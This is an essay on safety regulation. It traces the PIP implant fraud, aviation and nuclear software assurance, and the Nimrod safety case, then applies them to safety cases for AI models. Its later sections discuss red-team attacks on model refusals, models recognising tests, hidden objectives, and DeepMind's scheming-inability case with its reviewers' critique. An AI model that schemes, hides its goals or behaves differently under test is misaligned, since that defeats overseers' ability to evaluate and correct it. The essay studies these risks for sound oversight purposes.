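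French inspectors uncovered the fraud on a visit in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The implants could rupture early and their gel caused inflammation, so health authorities in France and elsewhere advised women to have them removed as a precaution. A court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

Nobody knows exactly how many women received the unauthorised gel. W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026) reports that PIP sold about half a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010 and exported 84 percent of its output to 64 countries. That would be about 250,000 women if each received two. A lawyer for the victims put the number at 400,000, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, which would mean many received only one.

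### The ruling in Schmitt

PIP was bankrupt, so women sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, brought her case in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if evidence indicates that a device may not comply with the directive, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

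A duty to act on warning signs protects patients only if someone is looking for the signs. An auditor who reads the quality manual and interviews the staff but never opens the accounts may see nothing suspicious, and under a narrow reading of *Schmitt* would have no duty to look further. There are still reasonable arguments for the judgment. The Court was interpreting a directive that allowed unannounced visits without requiring them. A notified body also has limited time, and a company with nothing to hide would gain little from having its accounts searched every year.

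The ruling also created uncertainty about whether notified bodies still needed to make unannounced audits, according to Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*.

### The French courts and TÜV

French courts have ruled both for and against TÜV. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon ordered it to pay each claimant €3,000, as the French government told the Assemblée nationale. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, and the women had to return the money, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018). The Cour de cassation annulled the reversal in October 2018 and sent the case to Paris.

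In a separate case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) announced in February that it was the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that more than 13,000 women were involved, although the later judgment lists about 8,500 parties. In May, the Paris court held TÜV partly liable but rejected many of the claims. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*, TÜV objected that the Paris ruling contradicted *Schmitt* and a decision that January by an appeal court in Versailles.

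The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in the Aix case in May 2023. TÜV had argued that only facts a notified body actually knows can count as warning signs. The Cour de cassation accepted the appeal court's view that the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly in records TÜV's auditors said they had checked. The anomaly justified an unannounced visit, which the appeal court thought would inevitably have exposed the fraud. Under this reading of *Schmitt*, a notified body can't escape its duty by overlooking an obvious warning sign.

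The court overturned part of the judgment. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, but the fraud began in late 2002, and TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. The judges sent the question of damages to an appeal court in Lyon. A woman who received her implants in 2003 may find it harder to show that TÜV's negligence harmed her, even if her implants contain the same gel as those sold in 2005.

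In January 2026, almost 16 years after the inspectors' visit, the Toulon court made its first final awards, to 371 women, most of them British. TÜV must pay each woman between €6,000 and €47,000. Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* explains that earlier payments were advances made while the courts waited for medical assessments, and that the women's lawyer expects further decisions over the next two years.

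### What the 2017 regulation changed

The EU replaced the directive with the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in April 2017, two months after *Schmitt*. Several of its provisions require checks that TÜV had not made.

| Subject | 1993 directive | 2017 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced audits | The notified body may make them | It must make them at random, at least once every five years |
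| Product samples | It may carry out or request tests during an unannounced visit | It must test an adequate sample of products during the unannounced audit, or samples taken from the production process |
| Materials in the riskiest devices | No general duty to examine purchasing records, according to *Schmitt* | It must test essential parts or materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought or made match the number of finished devices |

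The check on quantities addresses PIP's fraud most directly. If TÜV had made this check in November 2004, the auditors would have found a company producing thousands of implants without buying any of the approved gel. PIP used the unauthorised gel for more than seven years, so requiring an unannounced audit at least every five years would have guaranteed at least one, but perhaps only after most of the implants had gone on sale. The notified body also has some discretion over the quantity check, which is required only "where appropriate", and the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

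The regulation also requires stronger clinical evidence. Manufacturers of implants and of devices in the highest risk class must generally run clinical investigations. A company can rely on data from an equivalent device, but if a competitor makes that device, the company needs a contract giving it full and continuing access to the competitor's technical documentation. Companies that use the 510(k) route need no such contract. For implants in the highest risk class, a panel of independent experts can also review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence before that body issues a certificate.

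Better clinical evidence would not have stopped PIP, because even an excellent trial of implants filled with Nusil gel could still have revealed nothing about implants filled with something else. To rely on a trial, a regulator also needs evidence that the company is selling the product it tested.

The new rules have been slow to take full effect. Manufacturers complained that there were too few notified bodies, that certificates took too long and cost too much, and that they would have to withdraw useful devices. In 2023 the EU accepted that hospitals might face shortages and extended the transition for devices with old certificates. It moved the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, provided that their makers had applied for new certificates in time and met other conditions.

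Part of the difficulty is that the standard of evidence is unclear. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes a consultant who said that "no one knows" when clinical evidence is sufficient under the regulation. A manufacturer can pay for a long study and still not know whether its notified body will accept it. This complaint applies much less to the check on quantities, for which an auditor needs the purchasing records, the production figures and some knowledge of how much gel goes into an implant.

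## Software in aircraft and nuclear plants

Aircraft and nuclear plants need software that fails so rarely that testing can't confirm it, so their regulators often lack a check as simple as comparing PIP's gel purchases with its output. Aviation authorities prescribe how engineers develop the software and don't assign it a failure rate. Britain's nuclear regulator lets operators claim a failure rate but limits how low a rate they can claim.

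### One failure in a billion hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures in airliners by how much harm they could do. A failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, is classified as catastrophic, and the rules require it to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how manufacturers can comply, interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

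The International Federation of Airworthiness derives that number from a limit for the whole aircraft. If all of an aircraft's systems together may cause at most one accident in 10 million hours, and 100 different failures could each cause one, each failure is allowed a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system at this limit would have about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They don't consider the target unreasonable, since an airliner has many critical systems.

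By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years to log those hours, and 1,000 aircraft would take about 340 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They found that a tester running 10,000 copies of such a system at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

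Engineers have tried several ways to shorten the wait, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improving failure rate. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six programs. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

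Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two should fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

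Testers also cannot check whether software versions fail independently at the failure rates that matter. Suppose two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the risk more than 300-fold.

Faster testing helps only with systems that rarely have to act. A flight-control computer processes ten or more inputs a second, so in Butler and Finelli's example it needs over a million years of testing. If a system received one input a day and a tester could try each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone also has to check the answers.

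Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

### Development assurance and DO-178C

The FAA accepts that engineers can test simple systems exhaustively but may be unable even to list every state of a complex one. It therefore lets them use "development assurance", a planned and systematic effort to find and correct errors in a system's requirements, design and implementation. The worse the effects of a failure could be, the more rigorous this effort must be.

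For software, aircraft manufacturers generally follow DO-178C, which RTCA, a private American standards organisation, published in 2011. Its European equivalent is ED-12C. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting how often software will fail. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reprints its explanation, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Software instead gets a level from A to E, which determines how many objectives its developers must meet.

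| Worst effect of a failure | Maximum probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths | about 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
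| None | no limit | E | 0 |

Engineers use the probabilities for failures whose frequency they can estimate, such as a broken valve or a dead sensor, but don't calculate one for a programming mistake. A safety analysis can therefore show that an aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion target without an estimate of how often its software will go wrong.

Many of the objectives concern requirements and tests. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program should brake the wheels only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected automatic braking. The developers need at least three tests, one in which both conditions are true and two in which only one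 is true.

These tests are good at finding code that departs from its requirements. But if the requirements omit a third condition that matters for safety, the program can still pass every test.

### How the FAA recognises an industry standard

Another advisory circular, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), gives DO-178C legal standing by recognising it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software complies with airworthiness rules. The circular isn't a regulation, so a manufacturer can propose another method. A manufacturer that chooses the circular's method must follow it in all applicable respects, so it can't adopt only the convenient parts. It must also give the FAA any data the agency needs to verify that the software meets the objectives.

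Unlike a European harmonised standard, neither FAA circular gives manufacturers who follow it a presumption of compliance. Under the 2024 circular, the agency can demand more evidence if it learns that following the guidance would not produce a compliant aircraft. The circular also states that meeting the numerical targets provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. Most AI laws give much less guidance on what a good result proves.

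A manufacturer may still find it hard to use a different method. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) requires an alternative to DO-178C to ensure an equivalent level of software safety. Nobody has measured how much safety DO-178C delivers, so a company has no number to match, and following the standard is probably less risky.

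Past approval isn't enough for a manufacturer to reuse old software in a new aircraft. The FAA also expects the manufacturer to check the software's service history for safety problems and plan how to resolve them. If audits or problem reports have revealed weaknesses in the development process, the manufacturer must correct those too. The service history adds evidence from real flights that the original certification could not have included.

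### The service record and the missing evidence

The best argument for aviation's approach is its safety record. Airliners have relied on flight-control software since the 1980s, and investigators have rarely, if ever, traced a fatal crash to code that departed from its specification. Developers who must explain every requirement and test every decision probably make fewer mistakes.

But even a very good record can't show that the software meets the target. If a type of aircraft flew 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 3 per 100 million hours, 30 times the target. The record also depends on pilots, backup systems and cautious designers, so it can't show how much DO-178C contributed.

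A serious fault can also stay hidden for a long time. In October 2008, bad data from one unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 caused the flight-control computers to pitch the aircraft down twice, seriously injuring 12 people. Australian investigators found a flaw in how the computers handled that rare pattern of data. They knew of no other case of the flaw pitching an aircraft down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the related A340s.

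In the 1990s, Littlewood and Strigini objected that the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, demanded a very low failure probability but accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove that software met it. They concede that some people called this a caricature. Looking back in 2011, they found little hard evidence of how much recommended practices improve software. Engineers had not collected data on how often mathematically "proved" properties later turned out to be false.

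Defenders of DO-178B argued that if nobody can demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate, regulators are right to certify software without such a demonstration. This explains why a regulator can't insist on proof by testing, but it is no evidence that the process achieves that failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which practices are better still need to ask how likely each is to produce safe software, and that this is a question about probability.

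They also suggest that process evidence could support a more modest claim, about the chance that a program has no faults. Careful development is evidence for this because it aims to remove every fault. Suppose engineers are 99 percent sure that a program contains no catastrophic fault. If they are right, it will never fail catastrophically, however long the fleet flies, but if they are wrong, it could fail at any rate. Their confidence is useful to a regulator, but it doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a billion per hour.

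### The Boeing 737 MAX

A rigorous process can also start from a wrong assumption about the hazard. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in some conditions to change how the aircraft handled. It relied on one sensor at a time. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

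MCAS did what its designers had specified. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counteract it. In the crashes, the failed sensor also set off several other warnings, and Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of them at once. If Boeing had classified an unwanted activation as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have barred it from relying on one sensor.

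Congress responded with a 2020 law that led the FAA to strengthen its guidance. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to deal with a failure should now check that they will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time, and consider what happens if they don't. The FAA still considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew error. Once the manufacturer has judged that a warning is recognisable and the pilots' workload isn't excessive, its analysis may still assume that they will respond successfully, even though this is uncertain.

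### Two kinds of evidence for nuclear software

A nuclear reactor's protection system has to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. It may wait months or years before it has to act, so Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) measures its reliability as a probability of failure on demand. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year and the system has a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a shutdown will fail about once in 10,000 years. Engineers can test for that failure rate by simulating thousands of emergencies.

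In a common position that ONR publishes, nuclear regulators from several countries say it is widely accepted that assessing software takes more than testing the finished code. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) therefore asks for two kinds of evidence. The first, "production excellence", shows that the developers followed good standards from the first specification to the final installation and tested every function. The second, "independent confidence-building", comes from people independent of the supplier who examine the finished system, preferably with different methods. They may analyse the source code without running it, which can reveal faults that tests don't trigger.

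Stronger evidence of one kind can reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both must be sound. A supplier would fall short if it had excellent records but no independent examination, or if its system passed an outsider's tests but had been developed carelessly.

If the independent examiners find many faults, ONR also requires the operator to do more than correct them. The operator must go back through the production process to look for similar errors elsewhere, then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works. Under the same rule, an AI developer whose red team found four prompts that defeat a model's refusals would have to find out why its training had left those weaknesses, rather than just block the four prompts.

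### Claim limits and Sizewell B

ONR sets a claim limit, the most reliability an operator may claim from the evidence. Without a robust justification, the operator should claim no better than 3 failures in 10 demands for a computer-based system. Good evidence of both kinds can support a better figure, up to a limit that depends on the system's importance to safety.

| Safety class | Initial claim ONR would accept | Best claim if the evidence meets its criteria |
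|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

These figures should be conservative, with the operator 95 to 99 percent confident in them. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, compared with about 7,000 for 50 percent confidence. The tests must be independent and resemble real emergencies, with each type appearing as often as it would in service. The system must start every test in the same state, and the testers need a reliable way to tell whether it responded correctly.

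Even 46,000 tests without a failure don't replace the other evidence, because ONR regards statistical tests as support for a safety case that should rest mainly on examining how the developers built the software and what it contains.

The limit of 1 in 10,000 reflects ONR's judgment about current techniques, and the guidance allows for a stronger claim if software engineering improves. Littlewood and Strigini, whose work others have cited in support of such figures, deny ever proposing a fixed limit. They argue that applying the same limit to every system would be absurd, because a protection system might need only a few lines of code while air traffic control needs a vast network. A uniform limit may well be too strict for the simplest software, but it prevents an operator from using more paperwork to justify a bolder claim.

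The limit also affects how engineers design a plant. Sizewell B, a reactor on England's east coast, needed protection that would fail no more than once in 10 million demands, which is 1,000 times better than ONR now accepts from a single computer-based system. It therefore has two protection systems. According to ONR, the typical calculation used a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the primary system, which uses computers, and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary system. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10 million.

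The multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently, and the case for Sizewell B relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR says that, despite significant research, nobody has settled how to show that two complex computer systems are independent. ONR therefore expects a simple hardware backup where a plant needs better protection than 1 in 10,000. It may accept two different computer systems, but only after a special case-by-case review.

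ONR also warns its inspectors about operators who combine small claims for several less reliable computer systems. Five systems that each stop half of all dangerous events would appear to stop 97 percent of them, but a shared fault could disable all five. ONR advises that operators should claim no better than 1 failure in 10 for such systems combined.

Reliability requirements for protection systems have nevertheless risen. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the proposed UK version of the EPR, a newer reactor design, required protection 100 times more reliable than Sizewell B's. They found this discouraging because engineers' ability to verify such figures had not improved to match.

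### What these methods would require of an AI model

To use aviation's approach, a developer would first need to know what its model will be used for. Engineers can classify the failure of a braking computer because they know what it does and what happens if it stops. A general-purpose model might write a poem for one customer and control machinery for another. A regulator could assign it the strictest level based on its most dangerous use, but the developer would then have to write requirements precise enough to test. A requirement like "refuse dangerous requests" is too vague because it doesn't specify which requests are dangerous.

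The tests of code would also reveal little about a language model. The model runs on a fairly short program that multiplies and adds numbers, and its behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned values called weights. A few prompts might run every statement in the program without showing how the model would answer the next one. DO-178C also requires developers to link each requirement to the code that implements it, but the weights have no such links because nobody wrote them to meet particular requirements.

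Aviation bodies are developing methods for machine learning, but for systems much narrower than chatbots. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write industry standards, have been working since 2019 on a joint process standard known as ARP6983 and ED-324. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed guidance on making AI in aviation trustworthy. Its approach, called learning assurance, requires developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that their data represent those conditions. Engineers can list the relevant weather, lighting and viewing angles for a camera system that recognises runways, but nobody could write a comparable list of everything people might ask a chatbot.

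The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. Engineers can at least test the first kind in the form that will fly, whereas the second kind may change after they test it.

The British nuclear approach would suit some AI safeguards better, because it starts from the assumption that a complex system is unreliable. Suppose a developer relies on its model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen. Under ONR's default limit, the developer could claim only that the refusals would fail in no more than 3 cases out of 10. To claim more, the developer would need evidence of careful development and an independent examination of the final model. The examiners would struggle to find a substitute for source code analysis, because the tools for studying a model's internals are still unreliable.

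A developer could easily run 46,000 prompts but would find it hard to meet ONR's conditions for those tests. The developer doesn't know how often real attackers will use each method, and experts may disagree about which answers are harmful. If the model can recognise a test, its answers may not be independent of each other.

The developer might add a second AI model to screen the answers, then multiply the two failure rates, as the engineers did at Sizewell B. But both models could miss the same request if it were in an unfamiliar language. A regulator who followed ONR's reasoning would want a safeguard that works in a different and simpler way, such as requiring companies that make DNA to check each order against a list of dangerous sequences.

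Statistical testing is harder to apply to a hidden objective. A tester can count how often a model refuses harmful requests, but a model with a hidden objective may have only one opportunity to act on it, and nobody knows in advance what that opportunity will look like. ONR allows statistical testing only for systems that respond to separate demands, so even in nuclear engineering this method could not supply a failure rate for a system that acts continuously.

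## The Nimrod safety case and safety cases for AI

In Britain, a nuclear operator's reliability figures form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted them after a series of accidents, because companies that only had to follow design rules had little reason to look for dangers the rules missed.

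Several AI developers and governments have taken an interest in safety cases, which seem a natural remedy for box-ticking. But people can also treat writing a safety case as a paperwork exercise, as the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its contractors did with the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft.

### How the Nimrod safety case missed the fire

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling, collected in a bay in the lower fuselage and touched a hot-air duct. The crew couldn't reach the bay, which had no fire suppression system.

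The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded in his summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that a competent safety case would have prevented it. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, began the Nimrod's safety case in 2001 and did the first two phases. An MOD project team finished it in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

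BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The MOD team didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The MOD team later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

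An auditor would have had to compare two sets of records to uncover the fraud at PIP, but anyone who read BAE's reports could have seen the open hazards.

The compilers also got basic facts about the aircraft wrong. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, they relied on a fire detection and suppression system that the bay did not have. They thought the duct carried hot air only while the engines were starting, but crews used it throughout a flight. They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although couplings on the Nimrod fleet were leaking about 30 times a year in 1988.

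Crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base could have corrected these mistakes, but none of them had helped write the safety case and very few knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who assumed this thought they were documenting something they already knew, so they saw an open hazard as unfinished paperwork instead of a possible danger. The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because BAE's predecessor had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989 and the RAF had used the ageing aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

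In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE apologised and accepted responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures.

### Haddon-Cave's recommendations

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reprints his recommendations. Each type of aircraft should have a single, concise risk case, which the regulator would own and keep up to date with a single register of risks. The regulator and the armed forces should write these cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

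The MOD defined a safety case as a compelling argument "that a system is safe" for a given use. Haddon-Cave also proposed a new definition, under which a risk case would be "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable. An author who lists a serious remaining risk is doing the job properly under his definition, but under the MOD's the same entry looks like a failure to show that the system is safe.

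The government created the Military Aviation Authority in response to the review, but the MOD rejected the idea of risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. The authority's manual keeps the old definition and makes operators, not the regulator, responsible for the safety case. A good argument for making operators responsible is that a regulator that owns a safety case is badly placed to challenge it. The manual stresses that the system depends on someone testing the claims and assumptions objectively.

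"Home-grown" would mean something different for AI. An RAF crew that helps to write a safety case flies in the aircraft, so it is at risk if the case is wrong. An AI company that writes a safety case for its own model is in a position closer to BAE's, because it built the product and wants others to accept it.

### What an AI safety case contains

AISI describes a safety case as a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the scope, which is the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are switched on. In its example, the developer claims that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model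 and connect it to other software, after which the developer must write a new case.

The claim in a safety case has to be about an outcome. "We tested the model with the best available techniques" describes a process, so it can be evidence but not the conclusion. If a developer bases its case on its own capability tiers, as companies do under the EU code, it must justify those tiers by explaining why a model below the limit is safe enough. The reviewer should assume the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

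Developers can make four main arguments for a model's safety: that it is unable to cause serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, that it would reliably avoid causing harm even if it could, and that other trustworthy AI systems have checked it. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use the first argument, because developers already test for dangerous capabilities. That argument fails once a model has those capabilities, and nobody had well-established methods for supporting the other three.

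AISI's *Safety Cases* lists five publications on such arguments between December 2024 and June 2025, including sketches of cases based on controlling a model, aligning it through debate and safeguarding it against misuse. In the earliest, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), the researchers start with ways a model could help with cyberattacks. They then choose proxy tasks to represent those dangers, decide how to run the tests and connect the results to the safety claim.

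Feakins and colleagues object that one claim in this template, that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack", rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Such an argument is the main thing a safety case is supposed to add to test results.

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates with standard types of claim, argument and evidence. Templates can save work, but the Military Aviation Authority's manual warns that organisations should worry when all their safety cases start to look alike, because the writers may be fitting each system into an accepted structure instead of thinking about its particular dangers.

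### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to sell public access to a model and claims that doing so will not help anyone carry out a large-scale cyberattack. Its red team runs 40 separate campaigns to make the model produce a working attack on the software that controls a water treatment plant, and all 40 fail. The same team succeeds in 36 out of 40 campaigns against a version of the model without safeguards.

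The developer's argument has four steps.

| Step | Claim | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No campaign produced a working attack | The testers could recognise one |
| 2 | This red team would seldom succeed if it tried again | The 40 campaigns were independent and typical of its work |
| 3 | Real attackers would seldom succeed | They are no more skilled, patient or inventive than the red team, and the model behaves the same way with them |
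| 4 | Selling access will not help anyone carry out a large-scale cyberattack | Other targets are equally hard to attack with the model's help, and the occasional success would do little damage |

The result supports the first two claims well, although 40 failures can't rule out a success rate of up to about 7 percent. The unprotected version is a positive control, and the contrast suggests that the safeguards made a difference.

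**The red-team result stops supporting the argument at step 3.** The result shows how the model responds to the red team's methods, but step 3 is a claim about strangers who may use other methods and have months to try them. More campaigns by the same team would strengthen step 2 but not step 3.

On a checklist, the developer would write "red-teaming completed, no critical findings". That would be accurate, but readers would have to make the last two steps themselves, probably without noticing. In a safety case, the developer must state the assumption that real attackers are no better than its red team, and a reviewer can ask for evidence. The developer might then pay outsiders to attack the model, or narrow the claim by selling access only to vetted security firms and monitoring their use.

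### Google DeepMind's case and its reviewers

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. Tests on proxy tasks indicated that Gemini did not have both.

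For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months trying to show that Gemini was not safe to deploy. They found that the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They reached a similar conclusion about situational awareness. Much as in the water plant example, the evidence weakened when the argument moved from the test to the world outside it.

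The reviewers also criticized the first part of the argument. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues replied with examples of accidents that caused severe harm. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

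The Knight and CrowdStrike incidents both show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, which is enough to put DeepMind's premise in doubt. Both were accidents, though, so they don't show how easily someone could sabotage the same systems on purpose. Knight's loss was also below the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a threshold for severe harm, while CrowdStrike's was well above it.

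Other gaps were more basic. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" or say who would use the model in "internal deployment", which could mean use by a small research team or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.

### Does the format help?

DeepMind's case is good evidence that safety cases expose weak inferences. The reviewers could attack the premise about stealth because DeepMind had written it down. They praised the company for being unusually explicit about its argument and some of that argument's weaknesses. If DeepMind had published only the test scores, outsiders would have had to guess why it found them reassuring.

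The main objection is that a developer arguing for its own product will look for evidence that supports it. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases had become self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them argued that a platform was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. He had a similar worry about the diagrams engineers use to set out these arguments, because the goal at the top is that the system is safe and everything below is there to support it.

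AI developers have an additional conflict of interest because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful. A company may therefore be working to improve the same abilities that its safety case says the model lacks.

Starting a safety case late makes the bias worse. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy a finished model. By then the company has spent its money, and a serious problem may mean an expensive delay. If developers start the case before training, they can still change the training data or the design when they find problems with the argument. Buhl and colleagues also recommend starting during development and updating the case after release.

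Neither side has much data. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. These two examples suggest that the format makes weaknesses easier to find but doesn't make anyone look for them. BAE's reports contained hundreds of thousands of pounds' worth of analysis and listed the fatal hazard as open, but the independent adviser didn't read them. DeepMind's reviewers had no stake in the model and spent three months looking for faults.

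### Recording doubts and rejecting a case

Requiring a developer to record the evidence against its own safety case can counter its bias. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a case adapted from DeepMind's and links each to the part of the argument it threatens. One entry notes that two claims rest on the same proxy-evaluation method, so a flaw in that method could undermine both. Another notes that an assumption about oversight was withdrawn for lack of evidence.

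Some of the table's defeaters remain open, which doesn't necessarily mean that the case will fail. But the Nimrod shows that a duty to record doubts is too weak by itself, since BAE had recorded H73 as open and everyone signed anyway. A rule against signing off open hazards might not have been enough either, because the MOD team could close H73 by calling it "Tolerable". The team would also have needed to give reasons that somebody else could check. DeepMind's case had a milder version of this problem, because it listed several defeaters but did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

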